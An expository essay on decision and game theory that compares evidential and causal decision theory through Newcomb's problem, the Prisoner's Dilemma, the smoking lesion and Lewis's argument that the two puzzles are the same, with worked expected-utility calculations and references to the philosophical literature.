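# How one agent should condition its decision on another agent's hypothetical action

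## Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Game theory extends the study to several agents whose results depend on one another's choices. In both subjects, an agent often has to form a view about another agent's choice, and sometimes its own choice is evidence about the other's without influencing it. For example, if a woman is about to betray a partner who thinks just as she does, her inclination is evidence that the partner is inclined to do the same, even if the two cannot communicate. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether such evidence should count in her decision, mostly using two examples, Newcomb's problem (a puzzle about two boxes) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game about two prisoners).

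### Acts, states and credences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying and not studying are his acts. Passing and failing are the states, which he cannot simply choose. An act and a state together make an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how much he values it. To add numbers to the example, suppose that passing raises the utility by 10 and the effort of studying lowers it by 1.

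A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The student's credence that he will pass might be 0.5. The conditional probability of a state S given an act A is P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. The student might give himself a 0.8 chance of passing given that he studies and 0.3 given that he does not, which fits an overall credence of 0.5 if he thinks he is 40% likely to study. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If passing has a utility of 10 and studying subtracts 1, the expected utility of studying is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and that of not studying is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he should study.

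One act dominates another if it gives a better outcome in every state. The dominance argument against studying is flawed because it leaves out the fact that studying raises a student's chance of passing. The states in the argument are passing and failing, and not studying is better in both because the effort would be wasted.

One event can raise the probability of another without influencing it. Suppose a coin is drawn at random from a batch in which half the coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second rises to 0.68, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. Two events are evidentially dependent when learning that one occurred changes the probability of the other, whether or not either causes the other. In the exam case, evidence and influence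 go together, but in Newcomb's problem, an action is evidence about something it does not influence.

### Newcomb's problem

The player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor, an agent who acts on a forecast of someone else's choice, studied the player. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The player knows all of this, and that the predictor is usually right, but does not know what the forecast was.

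| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Small changes to Newcomb's problem can turn it into a different problem. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists the conditions that keep it intact. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future. Nobody can alter the boxes after the prediction, and the player then has ample time to think. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. There is only one round, so the player has no reputation to build. To prevent evasion, Nozick's version also leaves the opaque box empty if the predictor expects the player to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss.

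The argument for taking one box depends on the predictor's record. Suppose the forecasts are right nine times in ten. A player who takes one box can then expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while a player who takes both can expect 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. If the player values money in proportion to its amount, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough to favour taking one box.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already either put the million in the opaque box or left it empty, and the player's choice cannot change that. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not, so two-boxing dominates. Nozick also imagined a version in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. He did not think that this changed the problem,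 and whatever the onlooker sees, the player gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

One-boxers reply that dominance depends on how the states are divided. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act dominates. On this view, a dominance argument is sound only if the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act one supposes, and the probability that the opaque box is full is not. Two-boxers answer that the exam argument failed because studying influences the result, whereas taking one box does not influence what is in the box. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates each act by what one would expect on learning that one does it, which supports one-boxing. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act can bring about, which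 supports two-boxing.

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, at what Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick discussed the problem in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", where he remarked that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly on what it is. Martin Gardner presented it in *Scientific American* in 1973, and readers sent in a large number of letters. Nozick went through the mail, and Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, gave him most of the next column on the subject. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox,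 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four denied that such a predictor could exist, and five proposed to cheat. These readers were not a representative sample, but specialists also disagree, and Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is older than Newcomb's problem. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists at Stanford.

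The police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can keep silent, which is called cooperating (with the other prisoner, not with the police), or confess, which is called defecting. If only one confesses, that suspect fares best and the other fares worst. Both are worse off if they both confess than if they both keep silent. The payoffs here come from *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024). They can be read as years in prison, written as negative numbers because they are losses. Each cell of the payoff matrix lists the row player's payoff first.

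| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | −2, −2 | −10, −1 |
| Row defects | −1, −10 | −5, −5 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each player prefers defecting alone (−1) to mutual cooperation (−2), mutual cooperation to mutual defection (−5), and mutual defection to cooperating alone (−10). Any numbers in the same order would do. Defecting dominates cooperating for Row, who gets −1 rather than −2 if Column cooperates, and −5 rather than −10 if Column defects. The same holds for Column. So two players who each follow dominance get −5 each, when they could have gotten −2 each by cooperating.

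Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When both players defect, each gets −5, and a player who switches to cooperating gets −10 instead. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can improve from −2 to −1 by defecting.

That definition assumes that the other players stay put. Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz (2025), in *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games*, object that players are wrong to treat the others' strategies as fixed, since in real social situations the others are changing theirs at the same time. They prefer to evaluate each act by its payoff conditional on the player doing it. But players can change strategies at the same time without responding to each other. The choices of two prisoners in separate cells may be correlated even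 though neither influences the other. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether a player may count on that correlation when deciding. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the dispute is literally the same in both cases, because a Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem.

### Four questions

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together questions that sound alike. An agent facing another agent might ask:

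1. What does my choice tell me about yours?
2. What does your choice tell me about the world?
3. What would you do if I chose differently?
4. How should I act when you respond to what I would do?

If two prisoners are psychological twins, one's choice can be evidence about the other's without affecting it. Suppose they reason so much alike that Row gives a probability of 0.9 to their making the same choice, whichever choice she makes. If she learned that she was going to cooperate, she would expect a payoff of 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−10) = −2.8. If she learned that she was going to defect, she would expect 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−1) = −4.6, so learning that she would cooperate would be better news. On the usual causal reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, the probability that Column would cooperate if Row did is just the probability that Column cooperates, because nothing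 passes between the cells. Defecting then saves Row at least a year in prison, whatever that probability is.

Leslie (1991) does not accept that reading. He imagines a universe whose two halves match, so that an exact double does whatever he does. If he were to throw stones, the double would throw stones, and Leslie takes this "would" literally. He coins the word "quasi-causing" for this relation, which he says is not true causation but is just as good for making sure that things get done. For perfect copies, then, he takes his own choice to settle what the other would do, so evidential and counterfactual reasoning agree. It is less clear how this applies to a twin who matches only nine times in ten, because his choice would not ensure the twin's.

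A further question is what someone's choice reveals about the world. In an example from Nozick, a man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease and would certainly have passed it on, while T was healthy. The gene for the disease also produces a bent for scholarship, which neither T nor the man's mother had. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer graduate school whether or not he has the disease. If a friend starts at even odds between S and T, and thinks that a son of S would choose graduate school with probability 0.8 and a son of T with probability 0.2, then hearing that he has enrolled should raise her credence that he has the disease from 0.5 to 0.8. His choice is evidence about his health, though her own choices are not, and his father would have been the same man if he had picked baseball.

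The man can calculate the odds himself, and Nozick considers what happens if he then takes up baseball to have the better odds. He calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, works through the better-known variant, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers then have more cancer than non-smokers, even if smoking is harmless.

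Nozick used his story against the rule that dominance applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. The man's acts and his parentage are not independent, yet following dominance is clearly right for him. Nozick concluded that the test should be whether an act influences the state. He was cautious about extending this conclusion to the boxes, writing that whoever settles a hard case by pointing to an easy one must also explain why the hard case seems harder. He held one-boxers to the same standard. One reader had declared the problem equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and in the open. But in that game the other party sees the move and would have acted differently had the move been different, and two-boxers deny that this is true of the predictor.

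That leaves agents who respond to what one *would* do, even if one never does it. Suppose a shopkeeper stocks goods worth $10, and chasing a thief costs her $20 in time and trouble. Once a thief has run off, chasing him costs more than the goods are worth. But if thieves can tell beforehand that she would chase them, they stay away and she never spends the $20. Since there is no chase for thieves to learn from, her protection comes from her policy, a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet.

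In Newcomb's problem the predictor is a responder of this kind, and the answer depends heavily on when one asks the question. A player's thinking before the forecast can still affect what goes into the box, so Neal insists on ample time for thought afterwards. Several of Gardner's readers said that if the forecast came after they had begun to consider the problem, they would try to settle on one box, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick thought these readers underestimated the predictor. A causal decision theorist can accept their effort to settle on one box in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time but still irrational to one-box once the boxes are filled, because the act has to be judged in the circumstances at the time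 of choice.

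## Two ways to suppose an action: evidential and causal decision theory

To evaluate an act, an agent has to suppose that she does it. She can add the act as a new fact to what she already believes, or she can imagine changing that one event and work out what would follow. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with Nazi Germany's failed attempt to build nuclear weapons. If a historian learned that Germany had such weapons in 1944, she would infer that something, perhaps sabotage, had prevented their use, since she knows that Hitler never used any. But if she imagines that the attempt succeeded, and leaves everything before that as it was, she will conclude that he would probably have used them.

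In Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT differ in how the player supposes that she takes only the opaque box. Under EDT, she supposes she has learned that she will take only that box, and concludes that the predictor probably expected this and put the million in the box. Under CDT, she imagines taking only that box while holding the past fixed, so her choice doesn't change what is in the box.

### The formulas

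Richard Jeffrey gave the classic account of EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The agent divides the possibilities into states, exactly one of which is true, so that an act and a state together settle everything she cares about. The value of an act A is then

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

where u is the utility of an outcome and Σ means adding up over all the states. V(A) measures how good the news would be that one does A. The states need not be independent of the acts, because the conditional probabilities already allow for any dependence. In Newcomb's problem the player can divide the possibilities by what is in the box or by whether the predictor is right, and V comes out the same. The formula also makes no mention of causation, which many philosophers have found hard to define.

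CDT needs something else in place of P(S | A). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that it should be the probability of a counterfactual. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the idea, starting from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. Their formula is

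U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O)

where A □→ O means "if I did A, outcome O would result" and the sum runs over the outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the player would get the million if she took one box is just the probability that the million is there. This depends on reading the counterfactual with the past held fixed. A player might instead think, "If I took one box, the predictor would have expected that." Philosophers call this backtracking, because it reasons from a different act to a different past, and with backtracking counterfactuals the formula would favour one-boxing.

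The formula also assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome would result. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows how the formula fails without one. Suppose that for $100 someone can buy a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land if she bet, then "it would land heads" and "it would land tails" both have probability zero. The bet therefore has a value of zero, and buying it is permissible under the formula.

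Lewis avoided this in 1981 with what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now, and it may specify chances instead of definite outcomes. His formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

With an even chance of heads, the bet is now worth −$99.50, as it should be. According to Gallow, the two causal formulas agree if each act has a definite outcome that would result from it, and if an outcome consists of an act and a state and settles everything the agent cares about.

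The credences in Lewis's formula are unconditional. Replacing P(K) with P(K | A) would give Jeffrey's V(A) again, since Jeffrey's formula works for any suitable division of the possibilities, including a division into dependency hypotheses. So EDT and CDT can agree on what each act would bring about under each hypothesis, but they disagree about whether an agent evaluating an act should treat it as evidence for one hypothesis over another.

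### Newcomb's problem at 90% accuracy

For a predictor that is right nine times in ten, Jeffrey's formula gives the expected payoffs stated earlier, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. For an accuracy of r, one-boxing has the higher value when r × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000, which simplifies to r > 0.5005. The threshold is close to 0.5 because the million is a thousand times the $1,000 in the transparent box. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* uses a more general condition, that the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. One-boxing can therefore have the higher value even if the predictor is poor at spotting one-boxers. If it left the million for 10% of one-boxers and 5% of two-boxers, one-boxing would have a value of $100,000 and two-boxing $51,000.

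The low threshold matters to whether anyone could face the problem. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has called even the 90% version science fiction. Neal replies that a predictor could beat the threshold with present technology by using statistical patterns in people's characteristics and histories. Neal also argues that taking both boxes is the rational choice in such a realistic setting.

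For CDT, there are two dependency hypotheses, one for a full box and one for an empty box. Let p be the player's credence that the million is in the box.

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has a value $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy can affect p, but a change in p changes both values by the same amount. A player who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two has p = 0.5, and values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. If she becomes almost certain that she will take both, p falls to about 0.1 and the values fall to about $100,000 and $101,000.

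The result holds only if she is sure she has no influence on the contents. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a person deciding what to take cannot tell whether she is the real player or the simulated one, whose choice determines what goes into the box. Neal concludes that in that case CDT, too, favours taking one box.

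### The argument from dominance

The case for taking both boxes can be laid out as follows:

1. The million is either in the opaque box or not.
2. The player's choice makes no difference to whether it is there.
3. In either case, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.
4. If one act pays more in every state, and the choice makes no difference to which state is actual, one should choose that act.
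5. So she should take both boxes.

The one-boxers' objection to the dominance argument depends on what "makes no difference" means. They reject premise 4 if it means "does not influence", and premise 2 if it means "does not change the probability of". The argument works only for someone who already has a reason to prefer the causal meaning.

Two-boxers argue that the player should take both boxes because a better-informed person would advise it. Nozick's onlooker, who can see into the opaque box, would recommend taking both boxes whatever it held, so the player knows the advice without hearing it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this argument against EDT, which favours one-boxing even though the player knows that two-boxing is best in light of all the facts.

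EDT also gives the player a motive to stay ignorant, as Brian Skyrms noted in 1982. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the box's contents unless she pays $100,000. If she follows EDT and sees what is in the box, she will take both boxes, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. At 90% accuracy, she can therefore expect $101,000 if she refuses to pay, and $900,000 − $100,000 = $800,000 if she pays and then takes one box. So she pays, even though knowing the contents would do her no harm.

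Ahmed accepts that two-boxing is best given the situation at the time of choice. *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz's blog post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that Ahmed thinks this "looks beside the point", because people who consider how things would be if they acted otherwise do consistently worse than people who don't.

### The argument from riches

That claim is the basis of the best-known argument for one-boxing, which takes its name from the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain'cha rich?”*, defend a version that Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, restates in steps:

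1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore CDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option.

Concluding that two-boxing is irrational requires the further premise that it is rational to follow whichever strategy everyone knows will do better on average.

Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer on average, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had the choice of getting a million, because their boxes held no million when they chose. In his word, irrationality was "pre-rewarded". A one-boxer who leaves with a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum. Similarly, people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class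 ticket does not make anyone rich.

Lewis did not think that this reply should move a one-boxer. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million for people who will make the choice that is irrational by the standards of EDT. No such predictor is possible if the player knows the arrangement, because the choice that goes with the million then has the higher value under EDT and so is not irrational by its standards. Lewis called the result a standoff, since one-boxers can consistently deny that a predictor could openly reward irrationality, while two-boxers think that this happens in Newcomb's problem.

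*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* raises another objection to the claim that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, a standard example in the free will debate, someone stands ready to make an agent do a certain thing if she shows signs of doing otherwise, but she does it on her own and nobody intervenes. Many philosophers hold that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this cannot also use the lack of opportunity to defend two-boxers. The objection does not apply to two-boxers who judge Frankfurt cases differently. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer argue instead that the sign of a rational person is how much wealth she creates in the long run, whatever amount she ends up with.

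Others have looked for cases in which followers of EDT end up poorer. Frank Arntzenius proposed a bet on baseball, in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the bettor chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. Either way, EDT favours the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So a follower of EDT always backs the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average. CDT favours the Yankees, and its followers gain 70 cents a game on average.

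Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of bets. Ahmed thinks we should compare bettors who have the same information. Those who back the Red Sox do better both among bettors who hear that they will win and among bettors who hear that they will lose. Schwarz replies that comparing acts this way means calculating expected payoffs with ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT requires. The argument from riches would then have EDT as a premise.

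Weatherson built a case in which the predictor gives the player no such hint. Only the player sees how a fair coin lands. She announces "Up" or "Down", and the predictor, which foresaw what she would plan to announce for each side of the coin, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. If it can't infer anything about the coin from the announcement, or didn't expect that announcement, it guesses at random. The table gives the player's payoffs.

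| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, player says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, player says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, player says Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say Up. After tails, a follower of EDT says Down, because she can expect 44 from it and only 34 from Up. But her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, and she averages 42, from 40 after heads and 44 after tails. Neither act dominates after tails, and causal theories differ about such cases. The theory Weatherson takes from Gallow recommends Up. Its followers say Up every time, so the predictor has to guess at random, and they average 127.

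Weatherson argues that the argument from riches favours different theories in different games, for reasons that have little to do with the choice in dispute. He does not conclude that EDT is false. If the 400 in the table were less than 60, followers of EDT would have the higher average, even though the choice after tails would be the same. A defender of EDT could still use Ahmed's standard. Among players who have seen tails, those who say Down do better, and the loss falls entirely on players who see heads. But this again compares only people with the same information, a restriction that Schwarz thinks presupposes EDT.

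Ian Wells published a two-stage case in 2019 in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of every version of CDT. The EDT followers pay at the first stage to prevent themselves from making a choice at the second stage that they can already see would be bad for them. Ahmed objected that followers of the two theories are not in equivalent situations at the first stage, since they have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson points out that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full.

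Schwarz thinks every argument of this type begs the question, including those on his own side. He would compare people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and among them two-boxers always get $1,000 more. Ahmed would compare people who have the same information, and among them one-boxers do far better. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral justification for his choice of comparison, and he sees none for Ahmed's.

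Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, tries to end the stalemate by changing the account of causation. He starts from a tension in the views of Lewis, who normally wanted credences to follow known chances but allowed that someone who trusts a crystal ball may reasonably follow the ball instead. Price argues that in some decision problems this amounts to following EDT. He proposes that causal beliefs by their nature constrain the conditional credences EDT uses, so that the two theories no longer conflict. He would then take one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, where he thinks causation is strange, and side with CDT in realistic cases. He expects both sides to suspect a verbal trick, and a two-boxer can certainly object that changing the meaning of "cause" does not change what is in the box.

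### Electric shocks

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, makes each theory look foolish in turn. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, works in a building with unusual electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks them either way, but slightly worse if they don't touch it. If it predicts no touch, it doesn't shock them either way, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, so Causey puts his finger in every outlet he passes and gets a shock each time. Children, cats and first-year students leave the outlets alone and don't get shocked.

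Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, wants to spare her visitor pain. Last week, a device predicted whether she would give the visitor a shock today. It gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she would not, and did nothing otherwise. Evidentia prepares to use a stun gun on the visitor, since one shock in total is better than twenty. The visitor remembers what happened last week and tries to tell her, but Evidentia covers her ears because either answer would make her shock pointless. She would then refrain, which is evidence that the device gave the visitor twenty shocks.

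Both situations have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both professors are wrong. Yet most people's first reaction is that both are behaving absurdly. Elga thinks at least one of these reactions is mistaken, perhaps because the audience half suspects that the outlets are ordinary. If Causey took that suspicion seriously enough, keeping his hands away would be the right choice under CDT too. Elga concludes that a full defence of either theory has to explain why the opposing intuition is so tempting. The play also weakens any attempt to settle the matter by intuition about one example, since changing the setting is enough to reverse the verdict.

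### The smoking lesion

Critics of EDT often prefer the smoking lesion, which needs no predictor. In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the story behind it, that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking does cause cancer, but the problem asks what a person should do if she believes that it does not. She enjoys smoking a little and wants very much to avoid cancer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns these utilities:

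| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | −9 |
| Do not smoke | 0 | −10 |

Suppose her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Jeffrey's formula gives smoking a value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not smoking a value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so EDT favours not smoking. For CDT, let c be her credence that she will get cancer. Smoking does not influence whether she gets cancer, so the same c applies to both options. Smoking has a value of 1 − 10c and not smoking has a value of −10c, so CDT favours smoking by 1 whatever c is.

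Many people who feel drawn to one-boxing still think that she should smoke. By giving up, she would lose a pleasure and gain only a reason to be optimistic about a gene she already has or lacks. Yet abstainers do better on average, just as one-boxers do. If a higher average return shows that one-boxing is rational, it seems to show that giving up is rational too. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that she can notice her desire to smoke and learn from it whatever smoking would reveal about the gene. If so, the conditional probabilities above are wrong for her, and EDT also recommends smoking.

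### The dispute in causal graphs

Statisticians call cases like the smoking lesion confounding and usually represent them with structural equation models. In these models, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes and a random term, and a graph shows the causes as arrows. Sjölander uses such models to define both EDT and CDT. For the smoking lesion, arrows run from the gene to smoking and to cancer, and from smoking and cancer to utility. EDT selects the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility among people who in fact do a. CDT selects the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do a. To calculate E(U(a)), one replaces the equation for the act with the value a and leaves the other equations unchanged. The intervention therefore changes how many people smoke but not how many have the gene.

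In Newcomb's problem, Sjölander includes a variable for the decision theory a person follows, with arrows to both her act and the prediction, because her way of reasoning may show in her brain activity or body language. He draws no arrow between the act and the prediction. He then considers a policy-maker who chooses which theory a whole population will follow and wants the highest average payoff. Let Δ be the amount by which adopting CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. If EDT leads people to take one box, CDT gives the higher average payoff when Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums.

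Here the number is an effect of the theory people follow, whereas in Lewis's condition the same number is a difference in what the two acts indicate. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is zero and followers of CDT earn $1,000 more than followers of EDT. If the predictor remains 90% accurate whichever theory people adopt, Δ is 0.8, and followers of EDT average $900,000 while followers of CDT average $101,000.

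In the smoking lesion, by contrast, a person's decision theory has no effect on her genes and affects how well she fares only through what she does. Sjölander proves that CDT then does at least as well as EDT if people have correct beliefs about the averages each theory uses. So a policy-maker could have good reason to teach CDT to potential smokers and EDT to future players of Newcomb's game. Two-boxers can agree, because the teaching would come before the prediction, while the player chooses after it.

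## Is the Prisoner's Dilemma a Newcomb problem?

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, with the other player in the predictor's place. He concluded that ordinary people often face Newcomb's problem, which would make it matter more than if it required an extraordinary predictor. If he is right, anyone who takes one box should also cooperate with a partner who thinks enough like them, and anyone who takes both boxes should defect.

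### Lewis's argument

Lewis starts by changing the prizes. Two players sit apart, and each may take $1,000 from a transparent box or leave it. If a player leaves the $1,000, the other player receives $1,000,000. Leaving the $1,000 is cooperating and taking it is defecting. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column leaves the thousand | Column takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Row leaves the thousand | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
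| Row takes the thousand | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

The payoffs have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Row's are the same as the Newcomb player's in every cell. Lewis describes Row's position in three statements:

1. She is offered a thousand dollars, which she can take or leave.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now has any effect on whether she gets it.
3. She gets the million if and only if Column leaves his thousand.

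The Newcomb player is in the same position except that she gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand. Lewis eliminates this difference by removing, one at a time, the features of the prediction that he thinks don't matter.

The prediction can be made before, during or after the choice, as long as the player cannot influence it. Making it in advance is a good way to ensure this.

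Newcomb's problem also doesn't require anyone to make a prediction. A computer might examine the player and send a pulse of current to a machine that fills the box, without anyone forming a belief about what she will do. The million only has to depend on some process whose result could warrant a prediction that she will leave the thousand.

One way to predict the player's choice is to make a replica of her, put it in a replica of her situation and see whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. The replica need not be a good one. Lewis averages two of the player's credences that the process predicts her choice correctly, one given that she takes the thousand and the other given that she leaves it. EDT and CDT conflict if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand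 divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005, the same as for the predictor.

The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner. Column may be a poor replica of Row, but a poor replica can be enough for a Newcomb problem. If Column is the replica, the Newcomb player gets her million if and only if Column leaves his thousand, which is Row's third statement. The same holds with the roles reversed, so Lewis calls the Prisoner's Dilemma two Newcomb problems side by side.

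The threshold is this low only because the million is so much larger than the thousand. With the prison sentences used earlier (−2 each if both cooperate, −5 each if both defect, and −1 for the defector and −10 for the cooperator if they differ), EDT favours cooperating only if Row thinks the chance of a match is above 0.75, assuming that chance is the same whichever act she chooses. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023) gives a version of Newcomb's problem with $1,100 in the opaque box instead of a million. In that version, EDT favours taking one box only if the predictor is right more than 95.45% of the time.

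Lewis concluded that one-boxers and people who would cooperate with a similar partner hold "one opinion in two guises", and he rejected that opinion. He thought a player should defect for the same reason she should take both boxes, however alike the partners are and however certain they are that they will decide alike. A one-boxer can accept the reduction and conclude that similar partners should cooperate, so the reduction does not itself support defecting. But it gives Lewis a reply to those who refuse to learn anything from what he called "goofball cases", because Prisoner's Dilemmas are, as he put it, "deplorably common in real life".

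### Which dilemmas qualify

Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems. A player can be nearly certain that the other will choose as she does without basing that belief on their being alike. Suppose Row is 99% sure that she will defect and, from Column's record alone, 99% sure that he will. Her credence that they will make the same choice is then 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.98. But if she learned that she was going to cooperate, she would still give Column only a 0.01 chance of cooperating. Lewis averages her credence that Column will match her if she defects and her credence that he will match her if she cooperates, which gives (0.99 + 0.01)/2 = 0.5. This is below the threshold, so EDT and CDT both favour defecting.

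Badici accepts cases like this but denies that they count against Lewis. Column is a good replica of Row if he reasons as she does, but a high chance that they choose alike does not show that he does. Lewis had also written in a footnote that even cases without a conflict could count as versions of Newcomb's problem, since they meet his conditions.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how to define a Newcomb problem. Sobel's case is one if meeting the three conditions is enough. If EDT and CDT must also recommend different actions, Sobel is right, and Badici grants that the thesis then needs at least some qualification. The stricter definition fits better with Lewis's first statement of his thesis, that the two are the same problem when considered "as puzzles about rationality", because a case where both theories favour defecting is not much of a puzzle.

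José Luis Bermúdez made a stronger objection in 2013. He argued that a game that meets the requirements of Newcomb's problem is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Column's choice can stand in for a prediction only if Row is highly confident that she and Column are good replicas of each other. But then Row cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and a player who sees only two outcomes as real possibilities does not believe she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

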